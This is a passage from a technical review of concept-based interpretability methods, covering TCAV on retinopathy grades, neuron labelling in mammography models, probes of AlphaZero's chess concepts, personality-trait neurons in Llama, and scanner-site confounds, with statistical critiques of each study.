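For grade 4, the TCAV scores were high for signs that doctors associate with that grade and low for an unrelated sign. The low score is weaker evidence than it looks. If the network ignored the sign, a step towards it should have no consistent effect. A TCAV score near 0 means that the step lowers the score for grade 4 in almost every photograph. The choice of negatives alone could cause this. If the CAV points from the diagnostic signs to the unrelated one, a small step along it has an effect proportional to

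effect of the unrelated sign − effect of the diagnostic signs

When the network ignores the unrelated sign, the first term is zero, and the result is negative whenever the diagnostic signs raise the score.

For grade 1, the concept scores were high for microaneurysms, as expected, but also for a sign labelled HMA (probably "haemorrhages and microaneurysms"), which is more common at grade 2. The network often graded mild cases (grade 1) as moderate (grade 2), and the doctor wanted it to give HMA less weight for grade 1. But a high concept score for grade 1 means that HMA makes the network more likely to predict grade 1, so it can't explain the errors. HMA would cause them only if it raised the network's output for grade 2 even more, and the researchers show concept scores only for grades 1 and 4.

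Krause and colleagues offer a simpler explanation for grades that are too high. Their network and a panel of specialists differed by at least two grades in 56 cases, and the network gave the higher grade in 53 of them. They attribute this to the low thresholds they chose in order to miss as little disease as possible. Their system checks the grades from most to least severe and assigns the first one whose probability exceeds its threshold. For example, if the threshold for "moderate" were 0.2, a photograph with a probability of 0.6 for "mild" and 0.3 for "moderate" would be graded moderate. TCAV cannot detect this effect because it examines the network's scores before the system applies the thresholds.

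Disputed labels are another problem. Krause and colleagues had three retina specialists grade photographs separately and then discuss every disagreement. Working alone, each specialist recognised only 74% to 82% of the cases that the panel later judged moderate or worse. When three general ophthalmologists graded the same photographs, the most common reasons for their errors were missed microaneurysms (36%), artefacts such as dust spots (20%) and confusion between microaneurysms and haemorrhages (16%). If the HMA examples contained many microaneurysms, the two CAVs would point in similar directions, and HMA's high score for grade 1 might partly reflect microaneurysms. Retinas with microaneurysms but no haemorrhages would be better negatives for haemorrhages. The TCAV paper also doesn't report how accurate the retinal CAVs were or test whether editing the signs in the photographs changed the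 grades.

### Mammography

Salahuddin and colleagues mostly avoided labelling images by hand. Their two radiologists helped choose the 763 concepts, 369 of which concern mammography, but the researchers used a model called Mammo-CLIP to match images to them. Mammo-CLIP was trained on mammograms paired with reports and can score how well any phrase fits an image. To label a neuron, the researchers took the 100 mammograms that activated it most and chose the phrase that fitted them best, allowing for how well it fitted mammograms in general. In their main experiment, they labelled Mammo-CLIP's own neurons. Those neurons also help compute the scores, so some agreement between neurons and phrases was built in.

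For breast implants, they did use a labelled set, with 42 images that showed implants and 42 that didn't. Four of the five images that most activated neuron 451 showed implants, and four of its five best phrases mentioned them. However, the chance that a random five of these images would include at least four with implants is

[C(42, 4) × 42 + C(42, 5)] / C(84, 5) ≈ 18%

If the layer has 2,048 neurons, as the final layer of this type of network does, about 370 of them would do as well by luck. An AUROC over all 84 images, which Salahuddin and colleagues don't report, would have been a much stronger test. By the formula in the section on chance, it would have to exceed about 0.76 to remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for 2,048 neurons.

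Neuron 242 has a similar problem with its labels. Its five best-matching phrases all contain "calcification," and the five images that activated it most all show calcifications, which are small deposits of calcium. But a radiologist could confirm only three of the phrases. The images showed no "secretory calcification," and a "stable calcification" can't be recognised without an earlier mammogram. The researchers suspect that the match depends more on the keyword than on the type of calcification.

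They also compared Mammo-CLIP with a network trained on everyday photographs, and found that Mammo-CLIP's neurons matched more of the mammography concepts. But they changed the labelling model along with the network. For the everyday network, they matched images and phrases using an image model and a text model that had apparently never been trained together, so the poor matches may be weak evidence about the neurons. In an appendix, they labelled both networks with the same general model, using everyday photographs, and the everyday network matched more concepts of both kinds. That isn't a fair test of mammography either, since the photographs contained no mammograms. A fair comparison would use Mammo-CLIP to label both networks on the same mammograms.

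The everyday concepts provide a rough check on false matches. Mammo-CLIP's neurons matched 240 of the 369 mammography concepts (65%), but also 58 of the 394 everyday ones (15%), which included objects, animals and colours. Few everyday concepts can appear in a mammogram, so a similar share of the medical matches may be false.

Salahuddin and colleagues did not alter any neurons. *Mammo-SAE* (Nakka, 2025) altered features computed from neurons, using a sparse autoencoder to convert the final layer's 2,048 activations at each image position into 16,384 features. The concepts were masses and suspicious calcifications, both already labelled in a public collection of about 20,000 mammograms. Keeping only about ten features for each class often preserved nearly all of a classifier's AUROC, while removing more than ten lowered it sharply.

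These results suggest that a few features carry most of the useful information, but Nakka ranked features by their average activation on positive examples without subtracting their average on negative ones. Features that are always active therefore rank high. One of the top features responded to the background, whether or not the image contained a suspicious calcification. Removing such features could also damage the model's performance in general, and the study didn't test this by removing random features that are equally active.

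### Chess

Chess avoids most labelling problems because a program can compute the labels. AlphaZero, a system from DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) tested whether its network had nevertheless learned human concepts. They defined each concept as a function of the board position. They wrote 116 of these functions themselves, such as one that checks whether a player still has both bishops, and took others, such as king safety, from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program.

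The positions came from 100,000 human games. Training sets for yes-or-no concepts had equal numbers of positives and negatives, with between 50,363 and 100,000 positions in total. For each concept, the researchers trained sparse linear probes on each of the network's 20 blocks, at many points during AlphaZero's training, and tested them on about 30,000 other positions.

They also trained the same probes on the raw board position, an untrained network and random labels, controls that the medical studies lack. Probes trained on random labels scored zero everywhere. For many concepts, scores were also low on the raw board and the untrained network, but rose quickly once the network had trained for about 32,000 of its million steps. In the trained network, scores typically increased over the first ten blocks. A probe for Stockfish's overall evaluation explained over 75% of its variation, and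 a second training run gave similar results.

The researchers split the data by position rather than by game, so there may be some leakage. With an average of one training position per game, about 1 − 1/e = 63% of test positions would come from a game that also supplied a training position. Leakage could inflate the scores, but it can't explain why they rose during training, because the same split applied throughout.

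Some concepts, many of them involving pawns, had scores near zero. In an earlier, longer version of the paper, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) explain how the probe itself could cause this. For example, a channel might be active at the square of any queen that the player can capture. A sparse probe may give weight only to the squares where queens are captured most often and miss the rest, even though the channel contains all the information. This may affect pawn concepts more because there are usually more pawns on the board than other pieces.

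Low scores can also come from the labels, because labels computed by a function are consistent but still reflect the choices of whoever wrote it. Stockfish's "threats" function adds up many threats and gives each a value. Probes for it did only moderately well, although probes for specific threats, such as a possible checkmate on the next move, did very well. The network may represent the threats but value them differently. The probe for Stockfish's overall evaluation made some of its largest errors in 12 positions where it favoured White much more than Stockfish did. In all 12, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation function can ignore such captures because a separate part of the program searches through them.

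The researchers acknowledge that a probe might detect a confound, and that testing on held-out positions would not reveal this. An intervention could, but chess concepts are hard to change one at a time. For example, if a queen is shielding its king from attack, moving the queen out of danger also puts the king in check. Changing the activations instead could produce a combination that never occurs in play. They describe their probe results as correlations, which don't establish cause and effect.

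They also fitted a simple formula that predicts AlphaZero's evaluation of a position from the concepts. Material (the value of the pieces each side has left) gained weight early in training, while king safety, threats and mobility gained substantial weight only from about 32,000 training steps. The 2021 version describes these as the points when the network began to use the concepts, but this evidence is also correlational.

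A search for human concepts also can only find what humans already know. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) instead looked for concepts in AlphaZero that are absent from human games. It kept only the concepts that could be taught to another AI system, and four leading grandmasters then studied examples of them.

### Personality traits

The Big Five are broad personality traits, such as Extraversion and Agreeableness. In *Psychological Concept Neurons*, Harada and Hamada (2026) defined each trait using a standard questionnaire of 60 short statements. The 12 statements about a trait were its positive examples, and the other 48 were its negative examples. The labels only identify which trait a statement is about, so statements about being quiet and about being outgoing are both positive examples of Extraversion.

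The prompt asked a language model to name the trait, and the researchers read the activations at the last token before the answer. A neuron that scores well at that token may respond to the meaning of the statement, or it may only help produce the word "Extraversion."

Linear probes could identify the traits starting about a fifth of the way through each model. The researchers trained each probe on 59 statements and tested it on the remaining one. But the questionnaire has about four statements for each of 15 narrower aspects of personality, so the training set usually contained three similar statements about the same aspect as the test statement. Holding out all four would be a harder test. Comparing the probes with a bag-of-words classifier could show how much of their accuracy comes from vocabulary.

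Harada and Hamada followed Suau and colleagues in ranking the MLP neurons of Llama-3-8B-Instruct by average precision for each trait. The top 10% for different traits overlapped much less than random sets would, which they interpret as evidence that the traits have largely separate neurons. Much of the low overlap could come from the method, because the positives for one trait are negatives for all the others. With five groups of equal size, a neuron's differences of means for the five traits add up to zero. Even for neurons that produce only noise, the scores for any two traits therefore correlate at −0.25. If the noise is bell-shaped, the top 10% would overlap only about 0.4 times as much as random sets. This calculation uses differences of means, but average precision should behave similarly. Shuffling the trait labels would give the right baseline.

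The researchers then set the top 30% of neurons for one trait to high values and those for the statement's true trait to low values. They measured how often this produced the intended trait:

| What they changed | What they measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons in layer 16 | The answer of a linear probe | Over 80% success for some traits |
| Neurons in layer 16 | The trait the model named | Almost no success |
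| Neurons throughout the model | The trait the model named | Up to about 50% success |

In layer 16, the same type of intervention could change a probe's reading but hardly affected the model's answer. Changing a probe's reading is therefore poor evidence that a model uses the neurons.

The success across the whole model is hard to interpret. Llama has about 459,000 MLP neurons, so 30% is roughly 138,000, far more than the 200 or so that were enough for verb agreement. Even if every neuron produced only noise, the top 30% would include neurons with an AUROC as low as 0.55. Changing this many neurons could disturb almost anything the model does, and it often named Extraversion when the target was a different trait. Harada and Hamada don't report a comparison with random neurons, or a test on statements they hadn't used to choose the neurons. The model also only named a trait, so the experiment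 doesn't show whether these neurons affect the personality it expresses in conversation.

### Hospitals and scanners

Medical images carry traces of the equipment that made them, so a probe may detect the equipment instead of the intended concept. Rahbar (2026) measured this in *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* with brain scans of 546 people from six hospitals and research centres. Linear probes on the deepest layer of three networks predicted where each scan came from. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.95 for a network trained on brain scans, 0.93 for one trained on CT scans and 0.96 for one with random weights. A probe on the raw scans, shrunk to 12 × 12 × 12 points, also scored 0.95. No probe for sex, age or autism diagnosis scored above 0.41 at any depth.

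The differences between sites persisted when Rahbar adjusted for the patients' age, sex and diagnosis. *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026) found a similar pattern in photographs of blood cells. Across 11 networks, probes scored an average of 0.997 for identifying the scanner and 0.891 for identifying the cell type. They identified the scanner almost perfectly even among cells of a single type.

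For a neuron search, this matters whenever the concept is more common at one site. As an illustration, suppose 80% of the photographs with a pigment network come from clinic A, but only 40% of those without one do. A neuron that recognises clinic A's camera perfectly, and nothing else, has an AUROC of

0.5 + (0.8 − 0.4) / 2 = 0.70

Scoring each neuron separately within each clinic removes this advantage, because it compares only photographs from the same clinic. Rahbar also recommends repeating every probe on the untrained network and on the raw input. Deleting the site information from the activations is riskier, and when Rahbar did this, the network became worse at outlining parts of the brain. According to *Dataset-Specific Encoding of Image Content Underlies Cross-Dataset Failure* (2026), this happens because the directions that carry the site also carry anatomy.

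### What a null result can mean

A search sometimes finds nothing. *FastCAV* (2025), which presents a fast way to compute CAVs, follows a common rule: if a linear classifier can't separate the examples well, the network hasn't sufficiently learned the concept. That is only one possibility, as the four cases show:

| Null result | Other possible explanations | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Retinopathy: the TCAV score is not significantly different from 0.5 | The CAV is inaccurate, or the sign raises the score in some photographs and lowers it in others | Test the CAV on photographs that specialists agree about, then edit the sign |
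| Mammography: no neuron receives a concept's label | The concept isn't visible in mammograms, the test images lack it, or the labelling model doesn't know the phrase | Collect labelled images of that concept |
| Chess: a probe scores near zero | The probe is too sparse, the information isn't linear, or the label combines several concepts | Try a less sparse probe and split the concept into parts |
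| Personality: changing a layer's neurons doesn't change the answer | Other layers carry the same information, or later layers compensate | Patch the whole layer, then several layers together |

After removing near-duplicates, Salahuddin and colleagues listed 54 mammography concepts that matched no neuron. Of these, 24 were terms from ultrasound or MRI, such as "radial folds," so finding no match was correct. Another six concerned architectural distortion, a subtle change in the breast's structure that can be clinically important. The researchers suggest that the training data contained too few examples, but the same shortage could have affected the model that assigned the labels.

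A null result also means little if the search could not have detected the concept. With 42 positives and 42 negatives, a neuron with a true AUROC of 0.70 would miss the threshold of 0.76 about five times out of six. Noise can also produce a false finding. When Rahbar compared trained and untrained networks on sex, age and diagnosis using a single split, the trained ones appeared clearly better in 5 of 30 comparisons. Only one of those differences remained when the results were averaged over 50 splits. Rahbar points out that all the networks did poorly on these targets, so the experiment may have been unable to detect a real benefit from training.

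One safeguard is to run the same search, with the same number of examples, on a concept that the network almost certainly represents. If that search fails too, the examples or the method are probably inadequate. In the melanoma study described earlier, the CAVs for rulers were fairly accurate with the same number of images as the medical concepts, so the number of images can't fully explain the poorer results for those concepts. But rulers are easy to see, and a better comparison would use an equally subtle medical sign that the classifier is known to need.
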